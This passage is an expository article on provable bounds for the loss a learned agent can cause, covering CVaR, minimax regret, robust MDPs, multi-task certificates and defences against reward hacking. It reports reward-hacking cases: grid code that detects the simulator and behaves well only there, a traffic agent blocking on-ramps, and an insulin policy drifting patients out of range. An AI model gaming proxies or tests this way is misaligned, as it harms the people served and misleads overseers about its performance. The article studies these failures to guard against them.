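# Provable bounds on exposure for learned agents acting under uncertainty across many tasks

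## What exposure means and what a bound on it states

A learned agent is a computer system that gets its behaviour from data or practice rather than from rules somebody wrote out. Such agents write software, steer robots and drive cars. The people who deploy them often want a proven limit on the loss an agent could cause, as well as a good test score. Such a limit is hard to get because the agent will meet situations that nobody tried beforehand, and it works towards a goal that nobody has managed to write down exactly. *Exposure* is the amount of true payoff that an agent could lose, relative to a stated reference, across the possibilities left open. A bound on exposure is a proven ceiling on that amount.

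### An agent on the energy grid

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that a utility provider uses to maintain the software behind an energy grid. The agent edits the codebase, runs tests and operates the software as new requests, data and logs arrive. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on everything it has observed. The *true payoff* is a function that scores outcomes by what the provider and its customers want. The agent has no access to this function, so it optimises a *proxy payoff*, a written or learned stand-in. In this example, the proxy depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Code that detects the simulator and behaves well only there would raise the proxy payoff without improving the grid.

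Researchers usually model such a situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the dynamics) that give the chance of each next state after each action, a starting state, a payoff for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later payoffs count for less. The *return* is the discounted sum of payoffs along one run. Because runs vary by luck, theorists mostly work with the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in an MDP $\mathcal{M}$:

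$$J_{\mathcal M}(\pi)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no end point, a steady payoff of 1 per step adds up to 10.

A *task* is one whole MDP. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) let tasks differ in their dynamics, payoffs and starting conditions. They treat each task as a draw from a *task distribution* that may be entirely unknown to the agent and its users. For the coding agent, another task might be another provider's grid, with older hardware and a different pattern of demand.

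### Three ways to measure it

Write $V(\pi,r)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the true payoff is $r$, and $\mathcal R$ for the *uncertainty set*, here the collection of payoffs that could still be the true one. Let $V_{\text{ref}}(r)$ be the value of whatever the loss is counted against. The loss under one payoff is then

$$L(\pi,r)=V_{\text{ref}}(r)-V(\pi,r),$$

and a measure of exposure turns the losses under all the payoffs in $\mathcal R$ into a single number.

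The choice of measure matters a lot, as an invented example shows. Policy A rewrites the grid's control software from scratch, policy B makes small changes that engineers review, and policy C does nothing. Payoffs 1 and 2 weigh cost against outages slightly differently, while payoff 3 puts great weight on the engineers' ability to take over by hand, which policy A removes.

| Policy | Payoff 1 | Payoff 2 | Payoff 3 | Worst result | Average of worst two | Maximum regret |
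|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (rewrite) | 10 | 9 | −20 | −20 | −5.5 | 20 |
| B (small changes) | 7 | 6 | −3 | −3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| C (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

**Worst case.** The worst-case measure is $\max_{r\in\mathcal R}L(\pi,r)$. Relative to doing nothing, A has an exposure of 20, B of 3 and C of 0, so a designer following this rule chooses C. When the reference is a fixed value such as zero, the rule is *maximin*, which chooses the policy whose worst result is best. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, find that maximin generally leads to conservative policies. In the table, for example, the rule would still select C if B's 7 and 6 were seven million and six million, because only the third column affects the comparison.

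**Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** averages the payoffs over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, so, unlike the worst-case measure, it requires probabilities. If the three payoffs are equally likely and $\alpha$ is two thirds, CVaR is the average of the two worst payoffs, and B is best with 1.5.

The measure comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave a formula that made it practical to compute. In terms of losses it reads

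$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_{a}\left\{a+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb E\big[(L-a)_+\big]\right\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. Policy B's losses against doing nothing are −7, −6 and 3. The minimum falls at $a=-6$ and gives $-6+1.5\times 3=-1.5$, a negative loss, which is the gain of 1.5 in the table. Notation varies between papers: Rockafellar and Uryasev state the measure by the complement $\beta = 1-\alpha$, with 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as common values, so their 0.95 refers to the worst 5% of cases.

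Rockafellar and Uryasev's first paper assumed continuous distributions, but a table with three columns is discrete. Their *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) extended the method to such scenario-based cases. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) explains that the boundary of the tail can fall in the middle of a lump of probability, which then has to be split. If $\alpha$ is one half, the tail for policy B holds all of payoff 3 (probability one third) and half the probability of payoff 2 (one sixth). The average over that tail is exactly 0, the same as doing nothing. A designer who cares about less than the worst half of cases therefore prefers C, and one who cares about more than that prefers B.

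CVaR can also be read as the expected loss after an opponent has shifted probability towards the bad outcomes in the most damaging way allowed. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) uses this reading to connect CVaR with worst-case planning. In *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021), the opponent may not increase any outcome's probability by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is two thirds, the factor is 1.5, so each probability of one third can rise to at most one half, and the opponent puts one half on each of the two worst payoffs. When $\alpha$ is one third, the opponent can put all the probability on the worst payoff, so CVaR equals the worst case. When $\alpha$ is 1, the opponent can't move any probability, so CVaR equals the plain average.

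The choice of what to average over matters as much as the choice of fraction. The probabilities can describe chance outcomes within a task with a known payoff, or uncertainty about the payoff itself. A small CVaR over chance outcomes offers no protection if the agent has the wrong payoff. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) takes CVaR over candidate payoffs, using human demonstrations as evidence about each. It contrasts a car that meets an unknown object in the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should treat the object as a hazard, while the robot risks much less by carrying on.

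**Regret and minimax regret.** Regret is the shortfall from the best available choice, judged once the truth is known. The reference now changes with the payoff:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,r)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',r)-V(\pi,r)$$

A designer who minimises the maximum of this quantity over $\mathcal R$ follows the minimax regret rule, the hedged measure of exposure. The best results in the three columns are 10, 9 and 0, so policy A has regrets of 0, 0 and 20, B has 3 in every column, and C has 10, 9 and 0. B has the smallest maximum regret, 3, and choosing at random among the three policies, with any weights, would not lower it. Regan and Boutilier explain that if the maximum regret is $\delta$, no policy beats the chosen one by more than $\delta$ in expected value, whichever payoff in the set is true. The rule goes back to the statistician L. J. Savage, who wrote *The Theory of Statistical Decision*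 (1951). Regan and Boutilier note that he suggested it without endorsing it.

CVaR and minimax regret both favour B partly because of the particular numbers in the table. If B's result under payoff 3 were −8 instead of −3, its maximum regret would be 8, still below C's 10, so minimax regret would still favour B. But B's average over the worst two cases would be −1, so CVaR would favour doing nothing. Minimax regret can also change its choice when a policy that nobody would choose is added. Suppose the original table included a policy D with results −100, −100 and 20. Nobody would choose D, whose maximum regret is 110, but it raises the best result in the third column to 20. That raises B's maximum regret to 23 and C's to 20, so C becomes the choice. A bound on regret therefore always depends on which policies the designer compared.

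### What the loss is counted against

Most of this arithmetic uses doing nothing as the reference, but there are other options. Brown and colleagues can measure loss against a human demonstrator, a kind of *reference policy*, meaning existing behaviour that a new policy is compared with or held close to. Theoretical work on reinforcement learning mostly uses the best achievable value, as in the definition of regret.

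Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to the best-case reference because it does not distinguish harm from missed benefit. Policy C, for example, has a regret of 10 but leaves everyone as well off as before. The authors also set aside worst-case value, the value a capable and malicious agent would bring about. The usual worry about AI is instead a system that does damage as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, much as people clear a rainforest without meaning to harm its animals.

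In place of these they propose two reference values. *Baseline value* is the expected return if no agent is deployed and human activity carries on. Anything below it counts as detrimental. *Orthogonal value* is the expected return of a trajectory, a sequence of states, that is unrelated to human preferences. Formally, the trajectory is statistically independent of the true payoff, and among all such trajectories it has the simplest distribution, the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Writing $V^{\emptyset}$ for baseline and $V^{\perp}$ for orthogonal value, performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, when

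$$V\le V^{\emptyset}-\eta\,(V^{\emptyset}-V^{\perp}).$$

One reference point is not enough to distinguish a small loss from a catastrophe. If a robot knocks over a vase, performance falls below baseline, so the broken vase is a loss. It is not a catastrophe, because the drop is a tiny part of the distance from baseline to orthogonal value, where everything people have built up is gone.

The paper computes both values in a toy world, a 48-by-48 grid where the designer wants the state to be near one cell and away from another. People have already moved the state towards the good cell and continue to do so. Baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting point and 3.7 from the improvement still to come. Orthogonal value is 0, because a trajectory chosen without regard to the payoff is as likely to end up near the bad cell as near the good one. An agent whose performance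 is 3.9 has therefore undone half the value of human activity.

It is easier to judge whether the drop is "catastrophic" in the paper's other example, the building game Minecraft. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city. Filling each of a billion cells at random from 440 block types would destroy the city, but the result would still be far better than the worst case, because it is very unlikely to contain the buildings the player would most detest. The argument is informal, and the paper concedes that the simplest distribution depends on the programming language and that one could contrive a language in which the best possible city has the shortest description.

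Their definition also averages over the designer's uncertainty about the payoff, unlike the worst-case measure and minimax regret. If the three payoffs are equally likely, policy A averages −1/3, slightly below the baseline of zero, even though it loses 20 under one of them. A designer who checked only the average would see little sign of that loss.

### The parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee about exposure has five parts: the quantity it limits, the uncertainty set over which it holds, a confidence level, a reference and a list of assumptions. Two results already mentioned fill them in quite differently. One is Regan and Boutilier's bound on regret. The other is a *certificate*, a computed bound together with its confidence level and assumptions, from Schnitzer and colleagues. Their certificate has three numbers, a performance threshold $B$, a risk $\varepsilon$ and an error probability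 $\delta$, and means that

$$\Pr\Big[\Pr_{\mathcal M\sim\mathcal D}\big[J_{\mathcal M}(\pi)\ge B\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon\Big]\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the unknown task distribution.

| Part | Bound on regret | Task certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Shortfall in expected return | Chance that expected performance on the next task is below $B$ |
| Uncertainty set | Every payoff in a stated set | Tasks from one unknown distribution |
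| Confidence level | None; it holds for every payoff in the set | $1-\delta$, over the sampled tasks and trial runs |
| Reference | Best policy for each payoff | The threshold $B$, which the user picks |
| Main assumptions | The true payoff is in the set; the dynamics are known | Independent samples; the next task has the same source |

The certificate nests one probability inside another. Suppose $B$ is a success rate of 0.8, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.01. The inner probability concerns the next task: on at least nine in ten new tasks, the policy succeeds at least 80% of the time. The outer probability concerns the sample of tasks used to compute the bound. An unlucky sample could make the bound wrong, and the method limits the chance of that to 1%. A single run can still fail on a task that meets the threshold. The certificate covers only the performance the evaluators measured,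 even if that was a proxy for what they cared about.

A true bound can also be *vacuous*, meaning no tighter than what was known without it. For example, if every payoff lies between −1 and 1, a theorem that limits the loss to 2 is vacuous because the loss could never exceed 2. Choosing a smaller uncertainty set can tighten a bound by excluding the worst cases, but the bound then relies on a stronger assumption, since a smaller set is less likely to contain the truth.

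### What the agent does not know

The uncertainty in these sets has three sources, and data reduces some more than others. The dynamics are the easiest to study, because anyone who runs the system can record what followed each action. Uncertainty about which task comes next shrinks as evaluators sample more tasks.

Payoffs are harder because, as Regan and Boutilier point out, nobody can observe a payoff function directly, except in simple settings with an objective measure of success. People struggle to turn preferences into exact numbers, they would have to do it for every state and action, and they easily confuse how good a state is in itself with how good it is as a route to other states. Marklund and colleagues add that even a designer who knew everything about the world could be uncertain. They call this *specification uncertainty*. The designer could write the preferences out in full,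 given enough time, but does not yet know what the result would say. More runs of the agent will not reduce this uncertainty unless somebody writes the preferences out or answers questions about what they want.

Sampling evidence describes only the cases it came from. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases used to derive a guarantee and those met in use. In a toy example from Schnitzer and colleagues, an agent must cross a corridor in five steps and may slip at each with probability $p$, so it succeeds with probability $(1-p)^5$. If the evaluators sampled corridors where $p$ is near 0.05, the agent succeeds about 77% of the time. In corridors where $p$ is 0.2, it succeeds about 33% of the time. The policy is the same and the mathematics behind the certificate is still correct, but the certificate's condition that new tasks come from the same distribution no longer holds. Some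 kinds of shift weaken a guarantee more than others.

Researchers have built guarantees in four main ways. Some plan for the worst payoff or environment in a stated set, and others keep the agent close to behaviour already known to be safe. A third group uses statistics to certify finished agents from sampled tasks, and a fourth seeks proofs relative to an explicit model of the world. Hedging across many possible payoffs falls between worst-case planning and maximising the average. Sceptics include Marklund and colleagues, who argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that specifying a safe payoff for a highly capable agent would take an impractically large number of bits. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can specify the payoff well enough for a bound to be meaningful, how much of a guarantee survives distribution shift, and whether it lasts over many tasks and long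 use, when the agent's own actions have begun to change the world it was tested in.

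## Planning for the worst payoff and the worst environment

One way to limit exposure is to list the environments and payoffs that are still possible and choose a policy by maximin, as in the energy-grid table. Researchers call this robust optimisation. If $\mathcal U$ is the uncertainty set and $J_u(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ when $u$ is the truth, the designer solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u\in\mathcal U} J_u(\pi).$$

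If the true payoff and environment are in the set considered, the chosen policy's expected return is at least its worst-case value over that set, and this bound doesn't require assigning a probability to each possibility. A second reason to plan for the worst case is that search can magnify errors. An agent that searches hard for high scores tends to reach situations where its model or proxy payoff errs in its favour, so an error that is small on average can be very large in the situations the agent brings about. A designer who plans against an adversary looks for those situations beforehand.

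The rule also works when a designer builds the uncertainty set from observations. In an exercise from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), if the procedure produces a set that contains the true dynamics with 95% probability, then with at least 95% probability the robust policy achieves at least the worst-case value the designer computed.

### Uncertain dynamics

Work on robust Markov decision processes goes back at least to 1973. Two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, laid the foundations of the modern theory. In the basic model, the payoff is known, but the dynamics could be any in a given set.

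In an ordinary MDP with a fixed number of steps, a planner works backwards from the last one. The value of an action is its immediate payoff plus the expected value of the state it leads to. This rule is the Bellman equation, and the robust version puts a minimum inside it:

$$Q_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\inf_{P\in\mathcal U_h(s,a)}\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big].$$

Here $Q_h(s,a)$ is the worst-case value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $V_{h+1}(s')$ is the worst-case value of continuing from the next state $s'$. Suppose restarting a server leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and a state worth 0 with probability 0.1, so the expected value is 9. If the set lets an adversary move up to 0.1 of the probability, the worst split is 0.8 and 0.2, and the planner uses 8 instead of 9 when it computes values for the previous step.

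The calculation works because the adversary's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choice for any other. This property, called *rectangularity*, splits one search over all possible dynamics into many smaller ones.

Treating the uncertainty about each action as independent can weaken the return an agent can guarantee, as an example from Grand-Clément shows. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. After each visit it returns to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing at random every time guarantees an expected return of 2.37. Choosing at random once, then repeating the action if it led to the good state and switching if it didn't, guarantees 4.29. But if the uncertainty about each action were independent, both actions might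 lead to the bad state, and no policy could guarantee more than 0.

Keeping such links between uncertainties makes the general problem much harder. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that finding the best robust policy for a general set is strongly NP-hard, according to *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018). No known method solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The 2013 paper also gave an efficient method for *s-rectangular* sets, a middle case where uncertainties can be linked across actions in the same state but not across states. For these sets, the best policy may have to randomise.

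Even computing the worst case of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from one by Joel Goh and coauthors, uses an agent with a single action, so its policy is fixed. The states are the points of a network, and the adversary chooses the probabilities of moving along its links. It can't choose them independently for each state, because the probabilities of moving into each state must add up to one, as must the probabilities of moving out. The agent earns 1 whenever it is at the starting point and 0 elsewhere, so the adversary tries to delay its return.

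With $n$ points, the average time to come back can't exceed $n$ steps, and the agent's return can't fall below $1/(1-\gamma^{n})$. The adversary can reach that lower bound only if the network contains a tour that visits every point once before coming back. Deciding whether such a tour exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, so a fast method for computing worst cases would also solve this problem. Without the rule about incoming probabilities, each state's uncertainty would be independent again and the worst case would be easy to compute.

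### Learning a robust policy from experience

The robust Bellman equation requires the nominal dynamics, the best guess at the centre of the uncertainty set, which a learned agent has to estimate from experience. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this called DR-RPO. The agent trains in a source environment, such as a simulator, to learn a policy that still works when the real dynamics differ somewhat.

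In the model, every transition is a known blend of $d$ unknown basic patterns. An adversary may shift each pattern by at most $\rho$ in total variation distance (the largest change in the probability of any event), so the algorithm solves only $d$ small worst-case problems at each step instead of one for every state and action. To encourage exploration, it adds a bonus for actions it has little data on. It also subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

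Gu and colleagues prove that over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the average gap between the agent and the best robust policy is at most of order $d^2H^2/\sqrt K$, ignoring logarithms. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many episodes. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1 per step, so with $H=10$ the gap cannot exceed about 10. If $d$ is 5 and the hidden constants equal 1, the bound is no tighter than this until the agent has completed 62,500 episodes. Because the bound applies to the average over all of training, it allows the agent to do badly early on, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so on a working power grid.

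A designer who can sample tasks could use CVaR as a milder rule. In *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023), Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues trained agents to do well on the worst fraction of tasks by giving them more practice on the harder ones. If the average is taken over the worst 5% of tasks, the opponent described earlier can make any task up to 20 times as likely. But tasks that the training distribution never produces still have zero probability, so the method offers no protection against them.

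### Payoffs that match the proxy in ordinary use

The grid operator's harder problem is the payoff. With the dynamics fixed, the mathematics is more forgiving, because a policy affects the return only through how often it does each thing. The *occupancy measure* $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Multiplying the return by $1-\gamma$ turns it into an average payoff per step:

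$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

This is linear in the payoff $R$, so finding the worst payoff is fairly easy if the uncertainty set has a convenient shape.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that in many realistic cases a proxy is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some states, so they do not define the set of possible payoffs by a constant bound on the proxy's error. They start from how designers write proxies, which is to picture typical behaviour and choose a score that tracks what they want under that behaviour.

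To state this formally, let $Z$ be the proxy payoff after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both measured under a reference policy. The proxy is *r-correlated* with the true payoff $R$ if

$$\mathbb E_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[Z\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r,\qquad r>0,$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the true payoff under the same policy. The proxy can be wildly wrong in situations that the reference policy almost never reaches.

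Laidlaw and colleagues define *reward hacking* as optimising an r-correlated proxy and ending up with less true payoff than the reference policy. One of their test cases is a simulated motorway where a few autonomous cars merge with human drivers. The true payoff is based on commute times and the proxy on average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. An agent that optimised the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

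Their remedy, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), penalises the agent for visiting situations that the reference policy rarely visits. It measures the departure by the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2=\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}\right]-1.$$

If a policy spends all its time in situations that make up one sixth of the reference policy's experience, and keeps their relative proportions, every ratio is 6 and the divergence is 5. If those situations make up one twenty-first, the divergence is 20.

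Writing $m$ for the mean of $Z$ under the new policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(m-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The agent therefore maximises the proxy minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and the multiple shrinks as the correlation rises. The theorem does not guarantee that any policy exists for which the right-hand side is positive, so a designer has to train a policy and check whether it is.

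Developers of chatbots usually penalise changes in the agent's choice of action, measured by a different quantity, the KL divergence. This penalty can miss a slow drift. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step. Each action looked similar to the reference's, but the patient's glucose settled far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true payoff over five training runs. Higher is better, and units differ between rows.

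| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | ORPO | Trained on true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

ORPO beat the reference policy in every environment. In the glucose simulation, the usual penalty on actions gave −73.4, slightly worse than the reference. The pandemic result is much weaker than the traffic and glucose results, because ORPO closed only about a ninth of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true payoff. The figures also somewhat overstate how well the method would do in practice, because they use the best penalty strength for each environment, which a designer who can't observe the true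 payoff wouldn't know.

### Deriving the worst payoff

ORPO optimises one proxy and adds a penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead apply maximin directly. They look for the policy whose worst result is best over every payoff that has correlation $r$ with the proxy. They fix the mean and standard deviation of the true payoff under the reference policy, which affects the units of the answer but not the ranking of policies. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the adversary's problem is

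$$\min_R\ \mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[R]=0,\quad \mathbb E_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[R^2]=1,\quad \mathbb E_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[RZ]=r.$$

**Change of measure.** The quantity to minimise is an average over the new policy's behaviour, while the constraints are averages over the reference policy's behaviour. Let $L=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ be the ratio of the two occupancy measures. Weighting by $L$ turns an average under the reference policy into one under the new policy, so $\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}[R]=\mathbb E_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[LR]$. Under the reference policy, $L$ has mean 1 and variance $\chi^2$, and $LZ$ has mean $m$.

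**Lagrangian.** The next step attaches a multiplier to each constraint, which acts as a price for breaking it:

$$\mathbb E_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[LR-\lambda_1RZ-\lambda_2R-\lambda_3R^2\big]+\lambda_1r+\lambda_3.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $R(s,a)$ to zero gives

$$R^*=\frac{L-\lambda_1Z-\lambda_2}{2\lambda_3}.$$

**Solving for the multipliers.** Substituting $R^*$ into the three constraints yields

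$$\lambda_2=1,\qquad \lambda_1=m-2r\lambda_3,\qquad \lambda_3=-\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}}{2\sqrt{1-r^2}}.$$

The negative root is the right one because the adversary is minimising. The worst payoff is then

$$R^*=rZ-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{L-1-mZ}{\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}}.$$

The correlation fixes the $rZ$ part of the payoff. The adversary uses all its remaining freedom to lower the payoff wherever the policy goes more often than the proxy score alone would explain.

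**The designer's objective.** Averaging $LR^*$ over the reference policy's behaviour gives the worst-case return, and the designer picks the policy that makes it largest:

$$\max_\pi\ \ r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}.$$

The constraint on $R^2$ makes the feasible set non-convex, so a point where the derivative vanishes need not be a minimum. Liu and colleagues resolve this geometrically. The constraints on the mean and the correlation fix two coordinates of $R$, and the remaining coordinates lie on a sphere. A linear function on a sphere has only two stationary points, its maximum and its minimum, so the solution with the negative root is the minimum.

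Their Theorem 1 follows at once. If the true payoff is in the set, and the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never did, then

$$J(\pi,R_{\text{true}})-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R_{\text{true}})\ \ge\ r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}.$$

Take $r=0.8$ and $m=2$, so the new policy scores two standard deviations above the reference on the proxy. With a divergence of 5, the guaranteed gain is $1.6-0.6\times1=1.0$ standard deviations of true payoff. With the same proxy score but a divergence of 20, the bound falls to $1.6-0.6\times4=-0.8$, so the theorem does not rule out a loss of true payoff.

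For the same two policies, the ORPO bound gives about 0.82 and −0.85. The max-min bound is tighter because it is the exact minimum over the set. But both bounds are positive under the same condition, $\chi^2<m^2/(1-r^2)$, where the threshold is about 11.1 in this example. The newer max-min method therefore can't certify an improvement for any policy that the ORPO bound would fail. Its advantages are that it gives a more accurate figure for the size of the gain or loss and ranks policies differently during training.

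Liu and colleagues prove that the divergence is at least $m^2$, so an improvement is provable only if the divergence lies between $m^2$ and $m^2/(1-r^2)$. The upper limit is 5.3 times the lower one when $r=0.9$, but only 1.1 times when $r=0.3$. In the second case, the new policy must favour situations almost exactly in proportion to their proxy score, which few real policies do.

### The experiments

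Liu and colleagues used the same five environments. In the pandemic simulation, an agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out political backlash. In the glucose simulation, the proxy measures the cost of treatment, while the true payoff measures the patient's health risk. In the tomato gridworld, a robot should water plants, but the proxy gives a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler. For the chatbot, a 70-million-parameter model supplies the proxy, and an 8-billion-parameter model stands in for the true payoff.

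The agents had access only to the proxy during training. Liu and colleagues tried values of $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best expected worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose and 0.4 for the other two environments. Max-min policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO in every environment. This is partly expected, because they optimise worst-case return and ORPO does not. The researchers claim only that their policies remain competitive on the true payoff.

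In a separate, more informative test, the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of payoff weights at each of several correlation levels and scored the finished traffic and pandemic policies on all of them. Max-min policies had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, though their advantage shrank as the correlation fell.

ORPO also had a practical fault. Both methods estimate $L$ with a discriminator, a neural network trained to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. In the original ORPO code for the traffic environment, the discriminator's loss stayed near 1.4, the loss it would get by guessing, so the penalty was based on a poor estimate of the divergence. With much longer training, the loss fell below 0.2 and ORPO's worst-case results improved. Longer training helped much less in the pandemic and glucose environments.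 Part of the estimate's error bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving that part takes 16 times as much data.

### Testing the assumptions

The theorem applies only if the true payoff is in the set, and nobody can check this from the proxy alone. Someone has to score a sample of ordinary behaviour by what people actually want. Engineers might do this for past shifts on a power grid, where they can recognise a bad outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a payoff model learned from human ratings should pass this check if it predicts well on the kind of behaviour people rated.

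Such a sample gives only an estimate of $r$, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the best value. Overestimating $r$ is dangerous because it overstates the guaranteed gain. In the worked example with a divergence of 5, the guaranteed gain is 1.0 if $r$ is 0.8, only 0.13 if $r$ is 0.5, and negative if $r$ is below about 0.45. Choosing the $r$ with the best worst-case return doesn't solve the problem, because each value of $r$ defines a different set of payoffs and therefore a different worst case.

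The condition on new behaviour is the most serious of the three. The correlation does not constrain the true payoff in places the reference policy never visits, so the worst payoff there has no lower limit, and a single visit voids the guarantee. For example, a coding agent might find a command that no engineer has ever run. Liu and colleagues found that some trained policies visited such places. They excluded these visits from the main worst-case figures and reported their frequency separately, so the main figures describe only the behaviour that the theorem covers. They detected no such visits in the pandemic and glucose environments, but they warn that the discriminator may have missed them.

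A designer can widen the reference policy's experience by adding random actions. In the tomato gridworld, 10% of the reference policy's actions were random. Adding random actions on a live grid would create some of the risk the bound is meant to limit.

### Is the rule too cautious?

Critics of worst-case planning usually object that it guards against bad outcomes that could never occur together. Goyal and Grand-Clément make this criticism of rectangular sets, which they call "quite conservative".

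One reply is to use a smaller set that preserves the links between uncertainties. In another example from Grand-Clément, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and a single unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1 affects both. In state 1, one action gives an average reward of $1-p$ and the other gives $-1$. In state 2, one action gives 0 and the other gives $2p-1$. The worst $p$ is 1 for the first action in state 1 and 0 for the second action in state 2. A rectangular set would allow $p$ to be 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, so the best guarantee would be 0. Because $p$ is the same in both states, the agent can take the first action in state 1 and toss a coin to choose its action in state 2. Its average reward is then 0.25, whatever $p$ is.

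Researchers have looked for uncertainty sets that keep some links between states and still allow a fast solution. Goyal and Grand-Clément model the transitions in many states with a limited number of shared factors. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) covers sets that link some states and leave the rest independent. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) puts a single limit on the total deviation across all states. But each link is an extra assumption. If $p$ could in fact differ between the two states, the coin-tossing policy could lose 0.25 on average, while the cautious one would still lose nothing.

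The corresponding reply for payoffs is to assume that the true payoff is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and distance between cars, so that the adversary can choose only the weights. Liu and colleagues built a version of their method on this assumption. A designer can use the worst-case weights to see which features the policy is most exposed to. This version did better than the general method when the worst payoff used the features it had trained on. When the true payoff included features missing from training, its performance declined, while the general method's hardly changed.

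Choosing the features takes knowledge of the subject. Liu and colleagues did not try the linear version on the glucose simulator, which offers many health measures, because they could not tell which combination a clinician would want. A designer who distrusts any smaller set can keep the large one and minimise the largest regret instead of maximising the worst return.

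## Hedging across many possible payoffs

People who favour hedging want an agent that does tolerably well under every payoff that could be the true one, rather than one that guards only against the worst. Minimax regret suits this aim because a payoff under which every policy does equally badly adds no regret, and so can't determine which policy is chosen.

### Computing minimax regret

To minimise the maximum regret when the dynamics are known, the designer chooses the policy's occupancy measure $\mu$ to solve

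$$\min_{\mu}\ \max_{R\in\mathcal R}\ \max_{\mu'}\ \sum_{s,a}\big(\mu'(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\big)R(s,a),$$

where $\mu'$ belongs to a rival policy that an adversary picks along with the payoff.

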